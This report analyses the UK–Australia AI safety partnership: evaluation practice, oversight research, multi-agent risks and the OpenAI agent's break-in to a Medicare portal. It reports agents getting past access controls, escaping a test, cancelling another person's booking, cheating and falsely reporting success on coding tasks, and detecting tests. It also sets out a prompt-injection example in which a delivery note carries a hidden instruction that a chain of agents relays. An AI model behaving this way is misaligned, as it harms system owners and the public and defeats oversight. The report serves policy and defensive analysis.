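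It is difficult to keep a model from detecting that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name and inferred who was operating it. The Network advises testers to report any sign that a model has detected a test, but a model may do so without mentioning it in its output.

In the language exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The judge often accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one Telugu test, a model gave step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertising campaign that used a company spokesperson without permission. The judge accepted the answer because it ended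 with a short discussion of ethics.

The judges disagreed with the humans more often in the leak and fraud tests, at rates of 15 to 36 per cent for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges tended to be too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so testers cannot apply the same correction to every language.

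Human reviewers also disagreed, such as over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. If one institute used human graders and the other an AI judge, errors on this scale could by themselves produce a 13-point gap between their results. Many Australians speak Mandarin or Hindi at home, so the Australian institute has good reason to check AI judges in those languages against people who speak them.

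### The guidance of July 2026

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said it would lead work on more detailed guidance, and the Network's guide appeared in July. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (24 July 2026) that Australia had contributed through its institute.

The Network says that testers should always grade in the same way but need not always use the same prompts. If the aim is to find the best that each model can do, each may need its own prompt. Two institutes checking each other's result on a single model should use the same prompt as well as the same grading method.

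The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It doesn't explain how to build a new test, interpret results, probe safeguards, or measure whether AI makes people more capable. It also leaves most of the detail on agents to other publications, so it offers little help with simulated cyber-attacks. Britain and Australia will have to agree on those methods themselves or wait for the Network's planned work on agents.

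Members of the Network also published short companion pieces. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), the Singapore institute recommends testing whole products as well as the models inside them. This would suit Australia's regulators, who mostly deal with products. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadians would still withhold dangerous details and material that could let developers train on the test.

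The French contribution, on working with limited resources, is probably the most useful to the Australian institute. It recommends starting with the decision the test should inform, running a light version first, and going further only if that finds something. The Network has not settled which steps a tester with little money can skip, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Britain and Australia could help answer these questions by running a full test and a cut-down one on the same open model and comparing the results task by task.

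## Joint research and exchange of staff

The two governments also promised research, and Australian officials have publicly linked one project to both countries. In July 2026 Charlton said that CSIRO was leading work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), with support from the Australian institute and "our UK partners". He did not name these partners or say whether they were giving money, advice or staff time.

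### CSIRO's question

The project studies how people can oversee and verify AI systems whose work is too large or too hard to check in full. In CSIRO's August 2026 article *AI Alignment*, Liming Zhu, a research director there, gives a small example of an agent going wrong. An Australian asked an AI agent to book gym classes. The gym's software did not enforce the limits it displayed, so the agent booked further ahead than it should have. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the agent cancelled somebody else's reservation.

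A person who read the agent's plan first would probably have noticed the cancellation. But if a company ran 10,000 of these agents a night and 100 of them planned to cancel a stranger's booking, an employee who read 100 plans at random would miss all the bad ones more than a third of the time. Other work is too hard to check even in small amounts. If the agents were designing laboratory experiments, the employee might read a dangerous plan and see nothing wrong with it.

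A second AI could read all 10,000 plans, but it could also be wrong. CSIRO therefore wants to combine AI supervisors with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. At the gym, a rule that only the account holder can cancel a booking would have stopped the agent even if an AI supervisor had approved its plan.

Adding more checks helps less if they all tend to fail on the same cases. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK institute examined a version of this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026). They considered a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. Some of that research has no clear standard of success, and people misjudge it in systematic ways. One such task is combining the evidence from many studies, which may share assumptions and may come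 from agents with the same training.

Suppose three AI supervisors each miss 10 per cent of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful plan in 1,000 will get past all three. If they are copies of one model and miss exactly the same plans, one in ten will get past them, and the second and third supervisors add nothing. Real supervisors would fall somewhere in between.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain are likely to be those that reviewers tend to miss. The paper cites developers' tests of current models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the argument mainly concerns harder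 work that people may soon hand over to AI.

The argument partly supports CSIRO's approach. A software rule or an undo button does not rely on a language model's judgement, so it is less likely to fail on the same cases as an AI supervisor. But CSIRO would have to measure how often its checks fail together, because separate success rates would not show this.

There is little work on this subject. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using "scalable oversight" in its production systems. The term covers methods that let people supervise AI systems that may outperform them. The paper also reports no known literature on scaling up human oversight to handle large volumes of AI output, a problem close to the one CSIRO is studying.

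Charlton expected results before the end of 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December. Zhu's article described the approach but gave no findings and did not mention Britain. Charlton did not give the project's budget.

### The UK Alignment Project

Australia helps pay for alignment research through a British fund. The UK AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The Australian institute joined the project's backers in February 2026, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and others, which brought the total to £27 million, according to the UK institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The UK institute did not say how much Australia gave, but the Australian institute's small budget makes a large sum unlikely.

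This is the clearest case of the two institutes putting resources into the same research. But Australia joined the fund three months before Charlton and Narayan signed the agreement, so the agreement did not lead to it.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects, with grants averaging about £450,000. Successful applicants can also get computing credits and help from the UK institute's alignment researchers. A grant to CSIRO could explain Charlton's reference to UK partners, but this is unconfirmed, and neither he nor Zhu mentioned one.

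One grant has a looser connection, through its ideas. It went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Zhu discusses Bengio's proposal as one way to supervise AI agents, then asks who would check the supervisor. CSIRO could test its combination of checks on such a system without either team changing its plans.

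In February the UK AI Security Institute said applications for the next round would open in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Australian researchers who missed the first round may have to wait, though the institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

### The Gradient Institute's work on interacting agents

On 10 August 2026 the Australian institute released its first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from its other early project. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote the report, and the industry department commissioned and paid for it. The project is Australian, and neither the report's acknowledgements nor Charlton's description of the work mentions the UK institute.

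The report follows one that the same group wrote for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in 2025. The department quoted Tiberio Caetano, Gradient's chief scientist, summing up the earlier work: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

An invented example shows how this can happen. A warehouse's agent reports that it has found no boxes of a certain medicine so far but has not finished counting. A wholesaler's agent enters zero in a shared stock list that has no space to note that the count is unfinished. Pharmacies' agents read the zero and order extra boxes elsewhere. Other buyers' agents detect the rush of orders, treat it as confirmation of a shortage, and stock up too, which soon makes the medicine hard to get. Every agent followed its instructions, and each company's own records might look normal.

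A malicious instruction can spread in a similar way. An attacker might hide an instruction in a delivery note for any AI reading it to send customer records to an outside address. The first agent can't send the records because it has no access to them, but it repeats the instruction in its summary. The next agent has access and accepts the summary as reliable because it came from a business partner. The attacker is to blame, but a test of the first agent alone might have found nothing wrong.

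Reid and colleagues sort such systems by how much common control exists over the agents:

| Setting | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | An insurer's internal system for processing claims | The organisation can change or stop every agent |
| Several organisations under shared rules | An online marketplace | Each organisation controls its own agents; other measures need agreement |
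| Open environment | Agents that meet on the public internet | Nobody controls the whole system |

The medicine shortage belongs in the second row. The warehouse could fix its own agent, but the participants would have to agree to add a column for unfinished counts. Reconstructing what went wrong would also be hard, because no company would hold all the records. The report therefore treats shared logs and reliable ways to identify agents as foundations for other controls.

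Speed is also a problem, because a failure can pass through several agents before a person has time to intervene. This limits the use of human approval, which is one part of CSIRO's approach. It works for a few critical steps, but thousands of agents would have to wait if each message between them needed approval. Reid and colleagues recommend relying more on automatic limits and controls that can act quickly enough.

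The report is a framework for thinking about these risks and does not measure how common they are. Consultations with Australian industry in mid-2026 found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose. Coding tools, which can create several agents to work on parts of a task, were an exception. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow jobs, and often only one was active at a time. The department calls the framework a world first, but its practical value will depend on whether companies use it before they connect their agents more closely.

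The National AI Centre published a plain-language account, *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), on the same day as the report. In this case, the two bodies divided the work as planned and without delay.

### Comparing the research agendas

According to Charlton, the UK institute's first research agenda, from May 2025, covered cyber misuse, science that could help people make weapons, autonomous systems, influence on people, and society's resilience. The institute's researchers also work on alignment, the science of evaluation, and control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI system can do.

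Australia's AI Safety Institute lists fewer research interests: how advanced AI behaves in complex settings or among other agents, how risks change as AI interacts with people and organisations, and how tests can better detect new risks. These interests overlap with the British work on autonomous systems, human influence and evaluation. The list does not include weapons or cyber-attacks, although the Australian institute partners with the Signals Directorate on cyber work.

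The institutes also have compatible interests in alignment. The UK alignment team set out to train honest AI systems with scalable oversight, through mathematical theory and experiments. Separate work from the AI Security Institute argues that alignment is largely a human problem, because training and oversight depend on people's judgements but researchers have paid little attention to how people make them. CSIRO has a related interest in combining human strengths with software. The UK institute could contribute theory and experience with frontier models, while CSIRO could test checks that combine human judgement and software in an ordinary workplace.

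The two institutes could also build on the Gradient report by running a simulated marketplace. They would give each trader an agent based on a different model, insert one false stock figure, then measure how far the error spread and identify which controls stopped it. Repeating the trial with agents all based on the same model would show how much shared weaknesses matter. Open models would be enough for a first version. The UK institute would contribute its testing software and experience of isolating agents.

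Australia could also use researchers outside government to check British findings. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, an attendee's account of the July event, describes work by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus estimated that, among models released since 2024, the length of hacking task that frontier models can complete had doubled every six months. The UK institute's February estimate was 4.7 months, but the two are not directly comparable because the institute used an 80 per cent success rate and Lyptus's method usually uses 50 per cent. Lyptus also found that GPT-5.5's success rose from 80.7 to 92.4 per cent when researchers retried its failures with a much larger token budget. Some of that rise came from having a second attempt, but the result still supports the British finding on token limits and comes from a different team.

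Several speakers at the forum thought Australia should specialise in safety evaluation, or in assurance, which includes auditing AI systems and investigating incidents. Specialising is more realistic for a small institute than covering the whole British agenda, but Australia would then depend on Britain for advice on the subjects it did not cover.

The researchers would already have some experience of working together. Staff from CSIRO's Data61 and the Gradient Institute contributed to the Network's language tests, which Britain helped to lead, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*.

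### Visits, secondments and hiring

The British government said the agreement would allow staff exchanges, but neither Charlton's July speech nor the Australian institute's description of its work mentions one that has taken place.

The easiest option is a short visit. An Australian engineer could spend two weeks in London learning to run one of the UK institute's simulations, then return with the code and notes. A visit costs little and leaves the home team short-staffed only briefly, but it is too short for the visitor to learn much about the decisions that testers never write down, such as when to distrust a surprising score.

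In a secondment, a researcher works at the other institute for perhaps six months or a year while keeping their job at home. The host gets useful work, and the researcher has time to learn its methods and get to know its staff. A secondment is the better choice for a joint experiment such as the simulated marketplace, which would need frequent design decisions. Working from separate countries would be slow because of the nine- to eleven-hour time difference between London and Canberra.

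Security clearance could be the biggest practical obstacle. The New York Times reported that the UK institute draws staff from intelligence agencies as well as universities and technology companies. A visitor without the right clearance might be unable to join its most sensitive cyber and weapons work. Australian clearances normally require citizenship, so a British researcher in Canberra might face similar limits. The institutes could avoid some of these limits by starting with open models and published methods. Developers' confidentiality terms might still prevent even a secondee with clearance from working on unreleased models.

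Pay is less of a problem for a secondment than for a new job because the home employer usually continues the salary, but someone still has to cover travel and housing. If the agreement follows the Canadian memorandum, the Australian institute would have to fund anyone it sent to London.

In a team as small as Australia's, sending one experienced engineer to London for a year could stop a project, and the engineer might find a better-paid job there and never come back. It would therefore be better to begin with a British secondment to Canberra, since Britain can more easily spare someone. The UK institute would still need a reason to lend a specialist whom AI companies also want to hire. A share in the results of the multi-agent work might be one.

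The Australian institute has so far gained British experience by hiring former staff of the UK institute. Charlton did not say how many, or in what jobs. Former staff can bring knowledge of methods and useful contacts, and they stay longer than secondees. Unlike an exchange, however, hiring them does not necessarily send anyone to Britain in return or require the UK institute's agreement. The recruits also may not discuss confidential work from their old jobs, and their contacts will become less useful as former colleagues in London change jobs.

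The Australian AI Safety Institute has also sought staff within Australia. Its *AI Safety Engineer* advertisement suggests that applicants might have three years' experience training, tuning, evaluating or operating advanced AI systems. The engineers turn researchers' designs into repeatable tests, and build and maintain the systems that run them. They would gain the most from time at the UK institute, but would also be the hardest staff for the Australian institute to spare.

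## Acting on findings: incident warnings and Australia's planned regulator

An OpenAI agent broke into a government website in Australia 16 days after the Australian institute opened. The institute heard about it three months later. The incident shows in unusual detail where a warning can be delayed, though it was not a failure of the partnership, since there is no sign that either institute had tested the model. It also strengthened the Australian government's case for a regulator, which would change the Australian institute's job and might affect what Britain can share with it.

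### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The company asked the model to answer research questions using published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement.

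The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an old website that Services Australia runs for researchers who want aggregated figures. The website rejected some of its requests, but the agent still got in. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

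| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the Australian institute and the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| From there to the public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

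OpenAI found the break-in only because it searched older activity for similar cases after an incident in July. In that incident, two of its models escaped from a closed test and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. The search involved billions of training and evaluation runs.

OpenAI's conduct in the four weeks after it recorded the incident is harder to excuse. As Hashim (2026) points out in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. Another executive met senior officials on 14 September, but neither executive appears to have mentioned the break-in. On 16 September OpenAI published a new policy that favoured disclosing incidents even when their significance was uncertain. It disclosed several other incidents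 that day, but not the Australian one.

By then OpenAI had emailed Services Australia, but at an address the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Staff found it on Friday afternoon during their daily inbox check, began verifying it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. Services Australia then told the Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. The Australian institute, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident that Saturday, nine days after the email. OpenAI and government officials held their first technical discussion of it three days later.

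OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days it took the news to reach the institute. The other nine days also matter because the government now plans to make developers report incidents quickly, and a legal deadline for developers would not make staff check the inbox more than once a day.

### What the agent accessed

OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. Marles said the portal held no medical records, individual claims, benefit payments or bank details. The agent did run commands, write files, and retrieve internal files and aggregate statistics. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report, notes that the information it took has since become public.

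OpenAI's two accounts conflict on whether the model accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had no evidence of this, but in its public statement at the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A defender who relied on the email might have seen no need to change the credentials.

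The accounts of three other websites also differ. Marles said in September that the agents' dealings with them appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's later statement was less reassuring:

- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried to get past access controls, without success.
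- A public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales gave an agent system settings and operational logs, but no records of individuals.
- At the Victorian health department, agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI could not tell whether they should have been able to.

On 2 October, the American broadcaster ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed a hack of another Australian government agency (*OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

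The Australian government and OpenAI agree on most of the main facts. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), a Reuters report, said Anthony Albanese complained that the agent "didn’t accept no for an answer" and that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the intrusion and the company's response. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reported that the company promised help for the affected agencies, money for cyber defences from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to draw lessons from the incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

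No Australian agency seems to have noticed the break-in. Albanese said in September that investigators would look into why.

### The partnership's part in the warning

No public source shows that a warning about the Medicare break-in passed through the UK–Australia partnership. In the published timeline, OpenAI gave the first notice. The UK institute probably had nothing to pass on, because the model was for internal use and developers choose which models to show the institute.

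The agreement may not cover such warnings. An official could interpret the UK government's promise to share "insights" as including news of a break-in, but a warning about a particular system must quickly reach the people who run it. The two institutes could agree in advance whom to call, at any hour, if either learned of an incident affecting the other's country. Australia's contact should probably be the Signals Directorate's cyber centre, with the institute copied in.

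The Australian institute could also learn from a mistake made by the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, agents in one of the UK institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. The institute says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems while the test was still running. By contrast, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, and found it only by searching old records. The Australian institute will be running its own agents, so it could immediately start monitoring outgoing traffic during tests.

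### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid multi-agency review of the incident. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted them all and said it had started work on them. It has not published the full report, and Albanese cited national security as the reason. Marles said the report made clear that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections". That is hard to reconcile with a break-in that went unnoticed for months, and outsiders cannot check his claim against the evidence.

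The reviewers asked the government to consider making it mandatory to report, within set deadlines, cyber incidents involving AI agents and cases of "misaligned" behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. They also suggested protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses.

Their most severe proposals concern criminal law. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that they recommended allowing criminal punishment for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". They also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider options for reform, which does not commit it to creating either offence.

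### Six duties for frontier developers

On the same day, Albanese and three other ministers announced the plan for a regulator. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists the six duties that any frontier AI company wanting to operate in Australia would have. The right-hand column below is this report's analysis, because the government has not explained how the duties would have applied to the Medicare case.

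| Proposed duty | What it might have changed in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Probably the most, because the agent was in training and could reach live websites |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Uncertain, because the direct harm was small and "serious" has no definition yet |
| Allow independent evaluation | Little, unless evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally |
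| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | It could have saved most of the 29 days or more before OpenAI's email, but not the time before OpenAI noticed |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Little by itself, since OpenAI published a disclosure policy without disclosing this incident |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Nothing directly |

The duties would apply to companies rather than to products. This matters because the model that entered the Medicare portal was never on sale, so a rule limited to products on the Australian market would not have covered it. A rule for companies operating in Australia could cover what they do in their own laboratories, but the government would still have to write this into the law clearly and enforce it against laboratories overseas.

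The regulator could impose "significant penalties", but ministers have not given amounts. The timetable seems to have slipped. In October the government said it aimed to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, UA.News' summary of an Australian ABC News report. By 10 November ministers were promising further details by the end of the year and a bill in 2027, Information Age reported. The government does not appear to have published a draft by early December.

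### Who would do what

The new regulator would enforce the duties. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian institute would supply technical expertise and oversight as global standards evolve. Information Age reported that officials said the institute would also carry out the independent safety assessments.

As an adviser, the institute could read test results from a developer or private evaluator and tell the regulator whether they were reliable. As an assessor, it would need access to the model, secure computers and enough staff to finish testing before a release. Its findings could also lead directly to a fine, so it would have to expect the developer's lawyers to examine its logs. The institute would still have no power to punish anyone, as officials intended when they designed it, but developers might not see much difference between it and the regulator.

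Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had given Albanese early advice in October, and each of the six duties matches one of its recommendations. The committee has since added some detail in a final report with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarised on 2 December. The committee wants developers to monitor risks actively and report incidents by clear deadlines. It also wants more funding for the institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

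The committee envisages evaluators who work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. In the Medicare case, an evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen the agent's behaviour without waiting for the company to report it. But the Australian institute's current budget could support at most about 30 people, and placing two evaluators at each of five companies would take up ten of them.

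The committee suggests that companies that train their models overseas could instead satisfy the rules by working with the international network of institutes or similar bodies. The developers of the leading American models would probably prefer this to Australian inspections, and it could make the UK institute's tests a way to comply with Australian law. British officials have not said publicly whether they would accept that role. They would have to decide what to do when a developer refused to take part, since they cannot compel one.

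### Britain's plans for agent incidents

Testing by the UK institute remains voluntary, and the British government has not announced an equivalent of Australia's six duties. But the government has used the Medicare case to argue for better preparation. In a London speech on 12 October, Kanishka Narayan called a breach of Britain's own cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable" (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*).

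Narayan announced that the government would work with the UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, to determine how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026)). The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* adds that this includes how to contain an incident and support the people it affects. The government will also examine how to identify and report near misses, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

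These are plans to study the problem. In March, an MP asked the government how the UK institute receives systematic information about incidents in critical infrastructure, in a written question published on Parallel Parliament. Seven months later, officials were still looking into how to collect reports of near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the only legislation he proposed to change was a bill on cyber security and resilience, to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services. That change would not require anything of the companies whose agents might attack those services.

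Protecting the targets is still worthwhile, because the Medicare break-in needed a weak website as well as a badly behaved agent. The minister responsible for Services Australia has since asked the agency to move the portal's data to a newer government platform. Narayan said that two British pilots had used frontier AI to help find and deal with more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems, and that a central monitoring service had cut the average time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Australia could adopt these methods without waiting for its new law, and they raise few of the confidentiality problems that come with test results on unreleased models.

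At the end of November, Andy Burnham called for AI developers to be open about risks and quick to report incidents. This is one of four safeguards he wants other countries to agree on, according to 10 Downing Street. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to a recent attack on Britain's welfare department that was still under investigation. For now he is asking companies to be transparent, while Australia intends to require it.

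### Analysis: could an Australian regulator use a British result?

Neither government has publicly explained how the planned regulator would treat findings from the UK institute. To see the likely difficulties, suppose the UK institute tests an unreleased model and finds that, when a research task is difficult, the model often attacks websites that block it. The developer adds a safeguard and releases the model in Australia. The UK institute wants to tell its Australian counterpart what it found.

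The first obstacle is getting the developer's permission. A developer might accept an exchange between two research bodies but object once one of them works with an enforcer. If the Australian institute had promised to use the result only for research, it could not simply give it to the regulator.

With permission, the regulator could most easily use the finding as a lead. It would know which behaviour to ask about and could use its own legal powers to demand the developer's records or a new test, so the British result would never have to be defended in court. A short summary might be enough, which would also limit how much of the developer's confidential information Britain shared.

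Using the same result to justify a fine would be much harder. The developer could point out that the UK institute had tested an earlier version, without the safeguard. It could also ask for the transcripts and settings, and for someone from the institute to explain them. The institute might not want its researchers to become witnesses against a company whose cooperation it needs. Australian testers would therefore have to reproduce the result on the version available in Australia and keep records good enough for a court.

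The finding might be more valuable as evidence of what the developer knew. If the UK institute told the company in March that its agent attacked websites, and the agent attacked an Australian one in June, the company could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. That would help a regulator show that the company had failed to manage a serious risk. It would also give developers a reason to be wary of letting anyone test their models.

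A developer whose model did well in a British test might offer the result as evidence that it had met its Australian duties. The regulator would need to know what the test left out, since a model that refused to help with biological weapons might still attack websites.

Results that the UK institute has published are easier to use because they are not confidential. The Australian institute could repeat the tests on open-weight models. The regulator could cite a published result openly and ask the company to respond, although the result might be out of date.

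### The arguments over the plan

Albanese argues that AI companies will lose public support in Australia unless the government sets rules for them, and that this has already happened in other countries that left AI without standards. Marles wants independent assessment because companies need to manage the risks of their models better, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The Medicare case supports them, at least on reporting, because OpenAI could have told the government in August and had a meeting with the deputy prime minister at which to do so, but it waited.

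OpenAI has not publicly opposed the plan, and a spokesperson said the company would work with the government on the legislation (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain, with companies training models in the country. The government also believes that local training would give it more "access and influence". But delaying enforcement until companies train models locally would be unwise, since the agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to a company that already wanted to expand in Australia.

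Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that before writing new laws, governments should consider enforcing the ones that already make unauthorised access to computers a crime. Australia has made little attempt to do this. In September Albanese promised urgent advice on whether to refer the case to the police, but in early November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI broke any law.

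The old offences might not fit because they usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. A "failure to prevent" offence would avoid this difficulty because it would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. The government would strengthen its case for such an offence by publishing the legal advice it received on the Medicare incident.

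**Missing definitions.** The government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Companies need a more precise definition to know whether the law applies to them. Piper Alderman suggests that the test could depend on the computing power used in training, on what a model can do, or on revenue. Each would cover a different set of companies. The government has also not defined "serious risk", "rapidly" or a reportable "incident", or said whether directors could face penalties.

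The events of June show that the reach of a reporting law would depend on how it defines an incident. The Medicare break-in was clearly unauthorised but did little direct harm. The attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare failed, and in Victoria even OpenAI could not say whether its agents had gone too far. A law that required reports only of serious harm might have covered none of these, but requiring a report every time an agent misbehaved could overwhelm the regulator, given that OpenAI had billions of runs to search. Parliament could ask for immediate notice when an agent gets into a non-public system, and for periodic summaries of failed attempts.

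It would also have to decide when the deadline starts running. If it starts when companies become aware of an incident, they could avoid the deadline by not checking their agents' activity. The committee's recommendation of active monitoring is therefore as important as its deadlines.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set capability requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society has an interest in professional standards for its members, but his question is a good one, and ministers have not answered it in detail. Staffing was already the Australian institute's main difficulty before anyone proposed giving it legal work.

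The government could require testers to reproduce a known result before they assess a company, rather than hold a formal qualification, which might not help much in a field that changes so quickly. The UK institute could supply a test and its own results on an open model, and Australian testers would have to get similar results or explain the difference. This would be a practical use of the partnership that doesn't need any developer's permission.

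Developers might share less with the Australian institute if it becomes the regulator's assessor, because a company may speak more freely to researchers than to a body whose advice could lead to a fine. Developers might send lawyers to meetings that used to be technical, or give the institute only what the law requires. The institute could then lose informal warnings and early research findings that legal duties would not replace.

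The usual reply is "limited-use" protections, which restrict how the authorities may use what a company tells them. With these protections, OpenAI could have reported the Medicare break-in knowing that the report itself would not be used to penalise it. The regulator could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on what it found. The parliamentary committee recommends such protections. The ministers' announcement of the six duties did not mention them, but the government has accepted the rapid review's recommendation to explore something similar.

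Another reply is that voluntary reporting had not worked well. Hashim notes that Google discovered in July that its models had hacked other companies, but disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. A legal duty to report incidents seems likely to produce more information than it would discourage companies from sharing.

The risk is greater for testing before release, because developers already share a good deal voluntarily with the UK institute. According to Piper Alderman, the committee's final proposal protects information that companies must give to certain authorities. It is unclear whether this would cover results that a developer voluntarily let the UK institute obtain and the UK then passed to Australia. If the law leaves that gap, developers could reasonably ask the UK institute not to share their results with the Australian one, and the UK institute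 would find it difficult to refuse because it tests only by consent.

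## How to judge whether the partnership delivers

The UK–Australia agreement was only six months old in early December 2026, so there is little evidence yet to judge it by. Britain began similar partnerships with the United States and Canada in spring 2024, and both have had more than two years to produce results.

### The UK–US partnership

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the aims of the memorandum that the British and American governments agreed on 1 April 2024. The two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, do research together, "explore" staff exchanges, and share information where laws and contracts allowed. They also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which an outsider could check. The public accounts of the Australian agreement contain nothing as specific.

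The two institutes arguably kept that promise when they led the Network's pilot with Singapore in November 2024. They also did something harder when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released, on 22 October and 5 December 2024 respectively.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards. The institutes gave each developer the findings before the model's release, then published them 28 days after Sonnet came out and 13 days after o1 did. The table gives the main scores in per cent, each next to the best older model's score on the same test.

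| Team and test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking tasks | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

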